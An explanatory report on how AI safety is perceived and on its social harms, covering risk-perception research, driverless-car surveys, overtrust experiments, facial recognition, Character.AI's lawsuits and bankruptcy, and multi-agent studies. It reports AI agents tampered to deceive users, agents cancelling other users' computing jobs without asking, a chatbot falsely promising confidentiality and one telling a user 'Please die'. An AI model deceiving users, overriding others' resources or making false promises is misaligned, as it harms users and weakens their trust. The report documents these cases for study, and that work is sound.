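A low benchmark score can therefore be enough to reject a system, such as a triage tool that ranks patients no better than chance, while a high score is a reason to begin a trial with real nurses and patients. In that trial, the hospital counts deaths and deterioration among all patients who arrive.

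## Safety as people perceive it: evidence from surveys and experiments

Nurses and patients will form an opinion of the triage tool long before researchers have followed enough patients in a trial to judge it. Researchers study these opinions by asking people how safe they feel, or by giving them a task and observing how much they rely on the system. The surveys mostly show that people are afraid, especially of driverless cars, while the experiments more often show that people trust AI systems too much, especially chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

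### What makes a risk frightening

Since the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic has studied why people fear some dangers more than others that kill far more people. Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of two clubs and a group of risk experts to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, bicycles and nuclear power. They also rated each one on nine characteristics, including whether the risk is voluntary, controllable and familiar, and whether people can think about it calmly or only with dread.

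Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. The students and the League of Women Voters members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it 20th. Yet both lay groups estimated that it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain their ranking. The prospect of a disaster explains part of it, but cannot explain perceived risk in general, because disasters matter little for most of the other 29 items.

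The experts agreed with everyone else about the nine characteristics. They too saw nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and dreaded, but their risk rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year. The experts and the public therefore disagreed less about the facts than about what should count as risk. There were only 15 experts, so their exact rankings mean little, but they differed greatly from the public's.

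Other characteristics can reduce fear. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list for journalists that Slovic reviewed, people fear fine-particle air pollution less than scientists think they should, because it is always there and few are aware of it. The factors can also have opposing effects. Vaccines, for example, arouse fear because they are man-made and given to children, but their benefit reduces it.

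All four of the best-known factors apply to some AI systems:

- Unfamiliarity applies to driverless cars, which few people have ridden in.
- Lack of control applies to their passengers, who cannot steer or brake.
- Involuntary exposure applies to pedestrians near a driverless car, and to patients whose hospital has bought a triage tool.
- Dread applies to talk of an AI catastrophe, and much less to software that sorts job applications.

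A chatbot on a phone has few of these features, since people choose to open it, use it every day and can close it when they like. Slovic's work therefore suggests that people will fear robotaxis more than chatbots, regardless of which does more harm. Slow effects, such as emotional dependence on a companion chatbot, might alarm people as little as air pollution does. These are inferences from older technologies, and researchers would have to test them on AI.

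Fear also spreads between people. To explain why events that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the public's response to a hazard. The response to the video of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus may have been amplified, since the car had hit nobody, but it was not necessarily mistaken, because the hazard was real.

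### How often feelings and crash records disagree

Road researchers have tried to count how often a measure makes people safer but leaves them feeling less safe, or the reverse. Sørensen and Mosslemi (2009), in *Subjective and Objective Safety*, reviewed 54 road measures that may affect vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They divided these into 125 more specific measures and judged that 78 (62%) improve both objective and subjective safety, while another 25 (20%) improve one and worsen the other. For most of the remainder, at least one effect was unclear.

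Much of this is informed guesswork, because researchers had directly studied the effect on subjective safety for only 14 of the 54 measures, and indirectly for another 14. For the other 26, Sørensen and Mosslemi had to rely on theory. They considered further research relevant for at least 50 of the 125 specific measures. Their finding that one measure in five has opposite effects on the two kinds of safety is a good reason to check both, but it is too uncertain to use as a rate for roads and provides no rate for AI.

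In a later study, *Crash risk and subjective risk perception during urban cycling*, von Stülpnagel, Petinaud and Lißner also report that crash risk and perceived risk mostly match. Lower speed limits, for instance, reduce both. But the researchers warn that crash counts can mislead unless adjusted for exposure, here the number of cyclists on each street.

Suppose 1,000 cyclists a day use a slow street that has four crashes a year, and 200 a day use a fast street that has two. The slow street has twice as many crashes but less than half the risk for each cyclist. A researcher who looked only at crash counts would conclude that cyclists were wrong to feel safer on the slow street. Some apparent errors of perception may therefore result from the researchers' choice of measure. Researchers should also compare perceptions with crash data more often. *Bridging the gap* (Costa, Marques and colleagues,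 2025) found that they often study cyclists' crashes and feelings separately.

### Fear of driverless cars

Surveys about driverless cars ask about comfort, fear, trust or safety, and the answers are not interchangeable. The table gives four recent examples. The first is from Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*. The second is an American Automobile Association (AAA) survey, described in Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The polling company YouGov ran the third. The University of Southern California (USC) ran the fourth, which the local news site MyNewsLA reported in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

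| People asked | What the question was about | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Comfort with riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable, 7% extremely or very comfortable |
| More than 1,000 US drivers, January 2025 | Fear of riding in a self-driving vehicle, and trust in it | 61% afraid, 13% would trust it |
| 1,000 British adults | Trust in driverless taxis | 79% trust them not very much or not at all |
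| 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, February to May 2026 | Safety from crashes in driverless vehicles such as Waymo's | 9% consider them safe |

All four show that most people are wary, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In AAA's survey, about a quarter of drivers neither feared a self-driving car nor would trust one. Reports of that survey also describe the same 61% differently, as "afraid" in Puma's account and "nervous" in FI Showroom's. In the British poll, 59% would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. At least 20% therefore had little or no trust in the taxis but did not rule out a ride.

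In a USC survey, Los Angeles residents rated driverless vehicles lower for crash safety than any other kind of transport, although insurance researchers found that Waymo's crash rate in the city was 71% below that of human drivers. The USC researchers could not tell whether people distrusted the cars' software or expected other drivers to react badly to the cars.

When the danger was harassment or crime by another person, about 23% of the same residents rated driverless cars safe, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A single question about whether the cars are safe would have combined the two dangers.

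Experience may reduce the fear. In the Pew Research Center survey, 40% of people who had already taken a driverless ride felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea, while only 5% of everyone else did. But only about 250 respondents had taken a ride, and people who are less afraid are more likely to take one. The surveys about roundabouts are better evidence that experience changes opinions, because they covered the same communities before and after construction. To test this for driverless cars, researchers could offer free rides to randomly chosen people and later compare their answers with those of people who got no offer.

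People can worry about a technology for reasons other than injury, and reducing accidents would not address those worries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that their greatest fear is job losses.

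### AI in general, and what experts think

Surveys about AI as a whole focus more on society than on accidents. Gottfried, Anderson and Park (2026), in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, surveyed 5,273 US adults in October. More respondents than before worried that AI was moving too fast. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the environment and on school education over the next 20 years rose sharply, and young adults drove the increase. These answers concern the social and environmental safety of AI, and few respondents can have based them on an injury of their own.

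Opinions about medical AI are more mixed. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Most accepted it for some tasks if a person reviewed the results. Respondents were split on whether it would improve patients' health, but about half expected it to damage the relationship between patients and doctors and the security of health information. A hospital that gave such patients only accuracy figures would leave many of their concerns unaddressed.

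Whether experts are calmer than the public depends on which experts are asked and what they are asked about. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, asked both groups the same questions in 2024. Of the 1,013 experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This gap resembles Slovic's finding about nuclear power.

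Specialists in AI risk can sound far more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. AI with dangerous capabilities received the highest figure, 21.5%.

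Taken literally, these are startling numbers. Even with some practical precautions in place, the panel gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 89% without those precautions:

1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 0.89

The risks overlap heavily, though. An AI-designed weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the implied total could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as the panel's beliefs, not as tested frequencies. They also note that experts may have had different harms in mind, and that the thresholds may not match in severity. For a large economy, losing $100 billion is much less severe than losing a million people.

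The Delphi study makes it hard to dismiss public worry about AI as mere ignorance, because many people who know the subject well are worried too. It cannot show that the public is right to fear driverless cars, since most of it is about other dangers. The public and the experts are both forecasting events that have no operating record, so nobody can check their answers as one could check an estimate of road deaths.

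### Experiments on too much trust

A survey can measure people's discomfort with medical AI without measuring how they respond to a confident answer from it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people written answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health service had written some of the answers, and a language model had generated the others, which physicians had sorted into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups.

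The participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. Many said they would probably follow the inaccurate advice, which could have harmed them or led them to seek unnecessary care.

Accuracy affected the ratings somewhat, so participants did not accept everything. But a patient reads one answer at a time, and an inaccurate answer that seems as good as a doctor's gives the patient no reason to check it. The study used an early language model, and its participants rated answers to other people's questions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which reduces the danger but may make the remaining mistakes harder to spot, because readers get used to correct answers.

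Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's help in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, with options ranging from care at home to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

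| | Right condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. Some left out symptoms that the model needed. In other conversations the model mentioned a correct condition, but the participant trusted it too little and did not include the condition in the final answer. People seem to have trouble telling a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones, so they can trust it too much and too little in the same conversation.

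The participants were not ill and worked only from a written description, whereas a real patient can answer follow-up questions about the pain. The models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking those questions. Still, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is a reason not to call a medical chatbot safe just because it does well in tests without a patient.

Agents pose greater risks because they act as well as advise. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people would notice an agent working against them. In the study, 303 participants carried out realistic jobs with the help of an agent that the researchers had tampered with so that it deceived its users. The nine scenarios included hiring, healthcare and software development.

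Only 8.6% of participants (about 26 people) noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% (about eight) correctly identified the deception. Yet 97% said they trusted AI agents, and about three-quarters were confident that they could perceive the risks of AI. Technical experts did worse than other participants in some scenarios. Li and colleagues suggest that the experts focused more on whether the agent was following a sensible process than on what it had produced.

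Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, perhaps because users took them as a sign that the system was being open. Warnings worked better if they interrupted the task and made the agent's work easy to check. Over 90% of people who came to recognise the deception said that they would be more careful in future, though this does not show that they would catch another deception.

These figures come from a laboratory study in which the researchers chose the deceptions and the participants did invented jobs with nothing of their own to lose. A manager hiring a real colleague might check more carefully, or might be in a hurry and check less. The study also does not estimate how often anyone tampers with agents in ordinary use. It does show that a user's failure to notice a problem is very weak evidence that there is none.

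### Calibrated trust

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) uses the term "calibrated trust", which comes from the researchers John Lee and Katrina See. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does when the outcome is uncertain. It is calibrated if it matches what the system can and cannot reliably do. Overtrust is unwarranted confidence in a system, and undertrust is the rejection of a system that is safe and reliable.

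Trust in an AI system has to be calibrated for each kind of task, because a person can be right about the system's average accuracy and still misjudge its accuracy on every task. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions about common colds correctly and 65% of questions about drug interactions. Someone who asks equal numbers of both and expects 80% of the answers of each kind to be right has the correct average, but will check too many answers about colds and too few about drugs, where a mistake could be serious.

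Combining safe or unsafe with trusted or distrusted gives four cases:

| | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for the use | A regular passenger feels at ease in a Waymo car on city streets. | A Los Angeles resident refuses to ride in the same car for fear of a crash. |
| Unsafe for the use | A driver lets a driver-support system drive without supervision. | Nurses know that nobody has tested the triage tool on children, and don't use it for them. |

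Waymo's car appears in both columns of the top row because trust belongs to the person, not the car. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots. It treats trust as a human attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the robot in a particular setting.

Overtrust in driver-support systems is common. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* describes an earlier AAA survey in which 22% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot to be able to drive the car without any supervision, which they could not do. The same survey found growing fear of fully self-driving vehicles. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) describes another survey, in which misuse of driver-assistance technology ranked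 among the biggest road-safety risks. Both surveys measured opinion rather than crashes.

Appearance, like names, can lead people to misplace their trust. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that an approachable robot shapes people's expectations before they have seen what it can do. A soft-looking robot can still injure someone if it moves fast or releases stored energy. Conversely, a robot that approaches quickly can startle people even if it would stop in time.

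The nurses in the table avoid harm because their distrust of the tool is warranted. If they distrusted all software, they would treat this tool the same way, but they would also reject one that worked well for children. A survey about a single product cannot show whether people's trust is calibrated, because that requires comparing how much they rely on good and bad systems, or on good and bad answers from the same system, as the study of medical advice did.

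Haritz and colleagues think calibrating trust is mainly a matter of learning, roughly but accurately, what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and how it fails. They propose teaching this in schools by having pupils use, alter and then build simple models. The proposal is sensible, but it rests on earlier research, and they do not test whether pupils' trust becomes better calibrated. There is reason for caution, because the technical experts whom the agents deceived knew more than most people about how software works and were sometimes easier to fool.

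### Is fear only a mistake?

Some engineers would say that perceived safety matters only as an error to correct. They would judge a system's safety by its record and use good communication to bring people's feelings into line with that record. The humane argument for this view is that misplaced fear can get people hurt. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If people avoid robotaxis out of fear and travel with average drivers instead, some of them will be injured as a result.

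It also gives the right result for medical advice. Readers found the inaccurate answers trustworthy, but their confidence did not make the answers safe in any useful sense and, if anything, made them more dangerous.

The opposing view is that perceived safety matters in itself, partly because fear is a harm. A patient who is afraid of the triage tool may spend hours in distress in the waiting room. Another may stay at home with chest pain, and the fear then damages their physical health even if the tool would have ranked them correctly. A hospital that counted only the tool's mistakes would miss both harms.

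If fear counts as harm, a company can apparently make its product safer by advertising. But an advertisement that reassured users of an inaccurate medical chatbot would also lead more of them to follow bad advice. Reassurance helps only if people remain as cautious as they need to be. It therefore makes sense to record fear and injury separately, so that a reduction in one does not hide an increase in the other.

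Hansson's doubt that a calculated risk captures everything essential also applies to consent and fairness. The people who ranked nuclear power first while expecting few deaths from it made no arithmetic mistake. They may have thought that a risk people cannot refuse is worse than an equal one they choose. A pedestrian could object to robotaxis for the same reason, since only the passenger agreed to the ride. Fairness becomes an issue if passengers in one district get the benefits while another district has the depots and the empty cars.

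These are real objections, but consent and fairness are separate from safety, as legitimacy and justice were in the housing software case. One hospital could get every patient's consent to a triage tool that made dangerous mistakes, while another could introduce an excellent tool without asking anybody. Calling both tools "unsafe" would obscure what each hospital should change.

Neither view is right about every fear, and the reasons people give are the best guide to which one applies. A Londoner who fears that a driverless taxi will crash might reasonably feel better after reading Waymo's record, but one who worries about taxi drivers' jobs would have no reason to, because the safer the cars are, the more drivers they are likely to replace.

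## Safety of communities and institutions: evidence from cases and studies of social harm

Social safety covers harms such as taxi drivers losing their jobs, and the term has three uses. Police forces and city governments use it, or more often "public safety", to mean protection from crime. Families who have sued chatbot companies are concerned with psychological harm and damaged relationships. Researchers who study discrimination or democracy focus on systemic harm, which affects whole groups or institutions.

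### Public safety and facial recognition

Clearview AI sells software that compares a photograph of a face with a huge collection of images. When journalists revealed that several Canadian police forces had been using the software, some of the forces replied that its use protected public safety. In February 2020 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, said it had to balance privacy against its ability to investigate crimes and protect Canadians. It referred to victims of online sexual abuse as "our most vulnerable".

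The law professor Kristen Thomasen (2023), in *Safety in Artificial Intelligence & Robotics Governance in Canada*, uses this case to argue that appeals to "public safety" can make people less safe. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than others, and a mistaken match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Several people, most of them Black men, have sued after such arrests in the United States. Thomasen adds that even a perfectly accurate system would extend police surveillance, which has long harmed some communities. Officials who justify the software on grounds of "public safety" count the crimes it may help solve but not these harms.

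Police have a good case for using facial recognition to help victims, since a child rescued from abuse is safer by any definition. The RCMP reported using Clearview in three cases, one to identify a suspect abroad and two to protect victims. But Canada's privacy commissioners found that Clearview had collected Canadians' photographs illegally, and the federal commissioner concluded that the RCMP broke the Privacy Act by using it. A parliamentary committee recommended a temporary, partial halt to police use of facial recognition.

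Three cases are too few to show whether the software does more good than harm. To find out, investigators would need to count the searches, the victims found and the false matches, and learn what happened to the people wrongly matched. Thomasen's article is a legal argument and doesn't include these counts. It does show that the police had not established that the software improved safety just by stating that as their purpose.

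### The abolitionist argument

Thomasen draws on writers who want to abolish police forces and prisons. They have to explain what would keep people safe instead, so they have thought hard about what safety is. One of them, Meaghan McDowell, uses the term "carceral safety" for the attempt to create safety by watching, punishing or removing people whom the state considers dangerous. This approach ignores the safety of those people, even though they are members of the public too.

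In a Swedish study that Thomasen cites, Ida Sjöberg and Katarina Giritli Nygren interviewed people about safety in their city. Users of a soup kitchen, whom the authorities treated as a threat to public safety, said the measures against them made them feel unsafe. A city that surveyed only shopkeepers and commuters could therefore report that safety had improved while overlooking the people its measures had made feel unsafe.

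McDowell contrasts carceral safety with "insurgent safety", which neighbours create by relying on and helping one another. Another abolitionist, Mariame Kaba, describes safety as people having what they need, including food, shelter, education and art. This idea is very broad, and critics of concept creep would ask what it leaves out. Thomasen concedes that it may not work as a legal definition and doesn't want every regulation to pursue it. She also notes that some people in communities harmed by policing do not want to abolish the police.

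As a more modest, practical step, Thomasen wants regulators to name their actual aim, such as preventing collisions, so that everyone can see what a rule does not cover. Canadian law often relies on "safety" without defining it, even where the penalties are severe. Endangering the safety of an aircraft can bring life imprisonment, for instance, but the criminal code does not define the term. Thomasen also wants governments to stop using "public safety" to justify technology that puts people in danger.

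### Drones and sidewalk robots

Canada's drone rules mostly cover collisions, crashes and property damage. The transport ministry also publishes privacy guidance, but nobody can enforce it. A drone hovering outside a bedroom window may therefore meet the safety rules and still help a stalker or make the person inside feel watched.

Thomasen's main evidence that airspace rules can backfire comes from the United States. In 2016, thousands of people gathered near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation to oppose an oil pipeline, and Indigenous journalists used drones to film the police. On 20 November, officers turned water cannons on demonstrators in freezing weather, and more than 160 people were injured, according to the Indigenous Environmental Network. Drone footage by the journalist Myron Dewey drew wide attention to what had happened.

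The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, restricted flights over the site. Police could still fly there, but the only other person with permission was a reporter who was neither local nor Indigenous. Official records show that police had described the demonstrators' drones as a danger to officers. Police had earlier asked for a flight restriction to "keep the media out" during the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri.

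The Ferguson case is the clearer abuse, because the stated purpose had nothing to do with collisions. At Standing Rock, a drone near a police aircraft could have caused a crash, so some restriction may have been reasonable. One journalist faced up to seven years in prison for allegedly flying a drone too close to a police plane, but a judge watched the video and found him not guilty. The evidence that the drones protected anyone comes mainly from their operators. The drones did not prevent the injuries of 20 November. Any protection came later, from a record that could help people defend themselves in court or hold officers to account.

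Thomasen prefers the approach that Toronto took in December 2021, when its council temporarily banned robots from the city's sidewalks. The council had heard concerns about people with limited mobility or sight, older people and children. A delivery robot may block a wheelchair or make a blind person reluctant to go out without ever hitting anyone, and a regulator who counted only collisions would miss both harms.

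The council acted on testimony, before anyone had measured how the robots affected access. That was sensible for a temporary ban, which gives a city time to collect better evidence. A longer ban would need to take into account the people whom robots could help. One delivery company said it wanted to work with disabled people on a safer design that would benefit them. This claim is self-interested, but the city could test it.

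### Character.AI, from lawsuits to bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them as friends, fictional heroes or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that year, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him, worsened his depression and manipulated him into taking his own life (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025, *Risk of What?*). The company offered its condolences and denied the allegations.

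Other families brought similar claims about children who had died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company settled multiple lawsuits in 2026, so those cases ended without a court ruling on whether its chatbots had caused the harm.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court document in which the company blamed high costs together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company was losing large amounts of cash. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence about how much harm the chatbots did, since high costs can bankrupt a company whether or not its product is harmful.

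The sale of the company has raised another safety problem. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), users' chat histories will move to the new owner with the chatbot platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

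The attorneys general of 42 states moved to block a bankrupt chatbot startup from selling its users' data. They say the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Leaving under-18 accounts out of the sale would protect only children the company has identified as children, and may miss a 15-year-old who registered as an adult.

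The sale also matters to users who believed their conversations were private. When consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". Jones (2026) quotes this promise from the attorneys general's court filing in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* and wants the court to pause the sale. A user who believed such a promise could be betrayed without being physically injured, and might later hesitate to confide in a human therapist.

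### What a case report can show

A case report can establish that something happened. Fearnley and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Gemini chatbot about households led by grandparents and received a message that called the user a burden on society and ended "Please die". If the transcript is genuine, this one case is enough to show, without a trial, that the company's safeguards can fail, and engineers can start looking for the reason.

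Showing that a chatbot caused a death is much harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot. A doctor who suspects that a drug causes a rash can stop the drug, see whether the rash clears, and perhaps try the drug again. No such test is possible after a suicide, but investigators can read the conversations, ask whether the person's depression began before or after the chatbot use, and look for other causes such as bullying. This may support a judgement about one person, though usually an uncertain one.

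Case reports also do not show how common a harm is. Suppose that five in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 2.1 million teenage users, that is about 105 deaths a year. If a chatbot raised the rate by a tenth, it would cause about ten more deaths, roughly the size of the random variation from one year to the next. A few lawsuits, or none, would not be enough to determine whether such an increase had occurred.

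Reported cases give a minimum for the number of incidents, provided the reports are accurate. The true number may be far higher, because many families never see the conversations and many users are ashamed to talk about them. Publicity can also increase the number of reports without any change in the harm. The same limits apply to the wrongful arrests, which show that facial recognition can put an innocent person in jail, but not how often it does so per thousand searches.

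Testers can measure how often a chatbot gives harmful replies by sending it a fixed set of prompts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent three chatbots prompts about eating disorders, including slang that people with these illnesses use. The chatbots promoted eating disorders in 23% of their replies. The testers chose the prompts to find failures, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. It is still worrying, because a teenager with an eating disorder is likely to use the same slang.

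### Experiments on chatbots and loneliness

Researchers can better identify the effects chatbots cause by randomly assigning people to different ways of using them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 adults who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or on any subject the participant liked).

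People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and spent less time with other people. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversations.

The link between heavy use and loneliness worries people most, but randomisation does not support it, because the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and participants decided how long to use it. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment also cannot show how they would have fared without one. The findings come from ChatGPT, a general assistant, and may not apply to Character.AI, whose characters play friends and lovers, often for teenagers.

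Other experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025), found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person and better than watching YouTube videos. Both findings could be true, since a chatbot may comfort someone in the short term but, if used every night for a year, replace friends who would have comforted them better. To test this, researchers would have to follow people for much longer than four weeks and compare them with a group that had no chatbot.

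### Safety, rights and democracy

A chatbot might satisfy each of its users and still damage their society, for instance by making it harder for voters to agree on basic facts. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that the technical work that dominates AI safety is inadequate for dangers like this. They point out that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

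Lazar is a philosopher, and Nelson led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They argue that companies and governments use unchecked digital technology to gain power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe therefore includes reducing the risks to those values. They propose a sociotechnical approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it. At a later workshop, according to Stanford HAI (2024), Lazar called for combining deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

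Suppose a city buys software that decides which neighbourhoods the police patrol. A technical team could test how well the software predicts reported burglaries. A sociotechnical team would also ask who reports burglaries, whether more patrols lead to more arrests for minor offences, and whether residents can challenge the decision. Even if the predictions are accurate, people in one district could come to distrust the police so much that they stop calling them.

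This account of where harm can come from is persuasive but difficult to turn into a test. Trust in the police depends on many things besides software, and there is no measure of harm to democracy comparable to crashes per mile for vehicles. A government that made "no harm to democracy" a condition for selling an AI system would have to specify what evidence could show that a system met it.

### When every user has an agent

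Some harms to groups are easier to test because researchers can build a small artificial society and change one thing about it. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) did this in *Worse Together* with AI agents that had to share something scarce. They created 77 scenarios across four settings: researchers' agents sharing a computing budget, programmers' agents waiting in line to add code to a shared project, a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arranging a group meal or trip.

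In each scenario the team compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a group in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for two of Anthropic's models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
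| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if a routine patient gave one up. The agents succeeded if they booked the urgent patient in time and found the routine patient a new appointment. The groups of agents often failed even when they had the necessary information. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer urgent patients something else, such as a place on a waiting list, while Opus 5's agents often booked them on a later day. Such an agent may seem polite and careful to everyone it deals with, even though a patient goes without urgent care.

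As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In another setting, assistants arranged a meal or trip for users, one of whom had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view in only 47% to 67% of cases. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the groups did.

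Better rules prevented much of the damage. With clearer instructions about urgent bookings, groups of Opus 5 agents succeeded 95% of the time in the clinic, compared with 84% for the coordinator. When an order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's earlier failures succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. The gap also nearly closed for some models in the clinic when patients gave all the relevant facts in one call. Separate agents therefore don't have to make a group worse off, but someone has to design the setting, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that real shared workspaces may have nobody in charge.

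The experiment is strong evidence that agents which each serve one user can harm a group, because the researchers changed how the agents were organised but kept the task the same. It is weaker evidence about society, because the users were simulated, AI systems helped write the scenarios, and the comparison was with a single coordinator rather than with people phoning the clinic themselves. A real clinic could do worse with separate agents than with a coordinator and still do better than it does today.

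A group can also score well while relationships within it suffer. Some models' agents repeatedly cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without asking. Groups where this happened usually got more valuable work done, but a researcher whose job had disappeared overnight would have reason to distrust the system. A coordinator has drawbacks too, because everyone must give it their information and accept its priorities. Whoever writes those priorities has power over the whole group, which is the kind of problem Lazar and Nelson want safety research to include.

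### Should safety engineers count systemic harm?

Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to include psychological harm in their assessments but leave out systemic harm. Engineers assess a risk by identifying what could go wrong, analysing how likely and severe it is, and deciding whether it is acceptable. The team concludes that engineers cannot reliably do any of this for systemic harm, because it often develops slowly and depends on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the software. For example, testing a model's answers will not show how millions of such answers affect an election.

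They believe psychological harm is more manageable, partly because psychologists already have questionnaires for distress and health services collect data on mental illness. Social media is a precedent. After research linked it to depression, addiction and poor body image, lawmakers widened their idea of online safety, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

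The team defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, so even frustration counts. A chatbot that frustrates people can still be safe if the risk is acceptable. Psychological harm can also affect people at work. One study of Dora, a system that talks to patients by telephone for Britain's National Health Service, raised the possibility that it would handle the easy cases and leave clinicians with only the difficult ones, which could exhaust them.

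To show how an assessment might work, Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in safety engineering:

1. The engineers put an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive content.
2. On the left they list its causes, such as poor monitoring. Between the causes and the event they add measures that could prevent it, such as more testing with hostile prompts.
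3. On the right they list its consequences, such as severe distress. Between the event and the consequences they add measures that could limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot.

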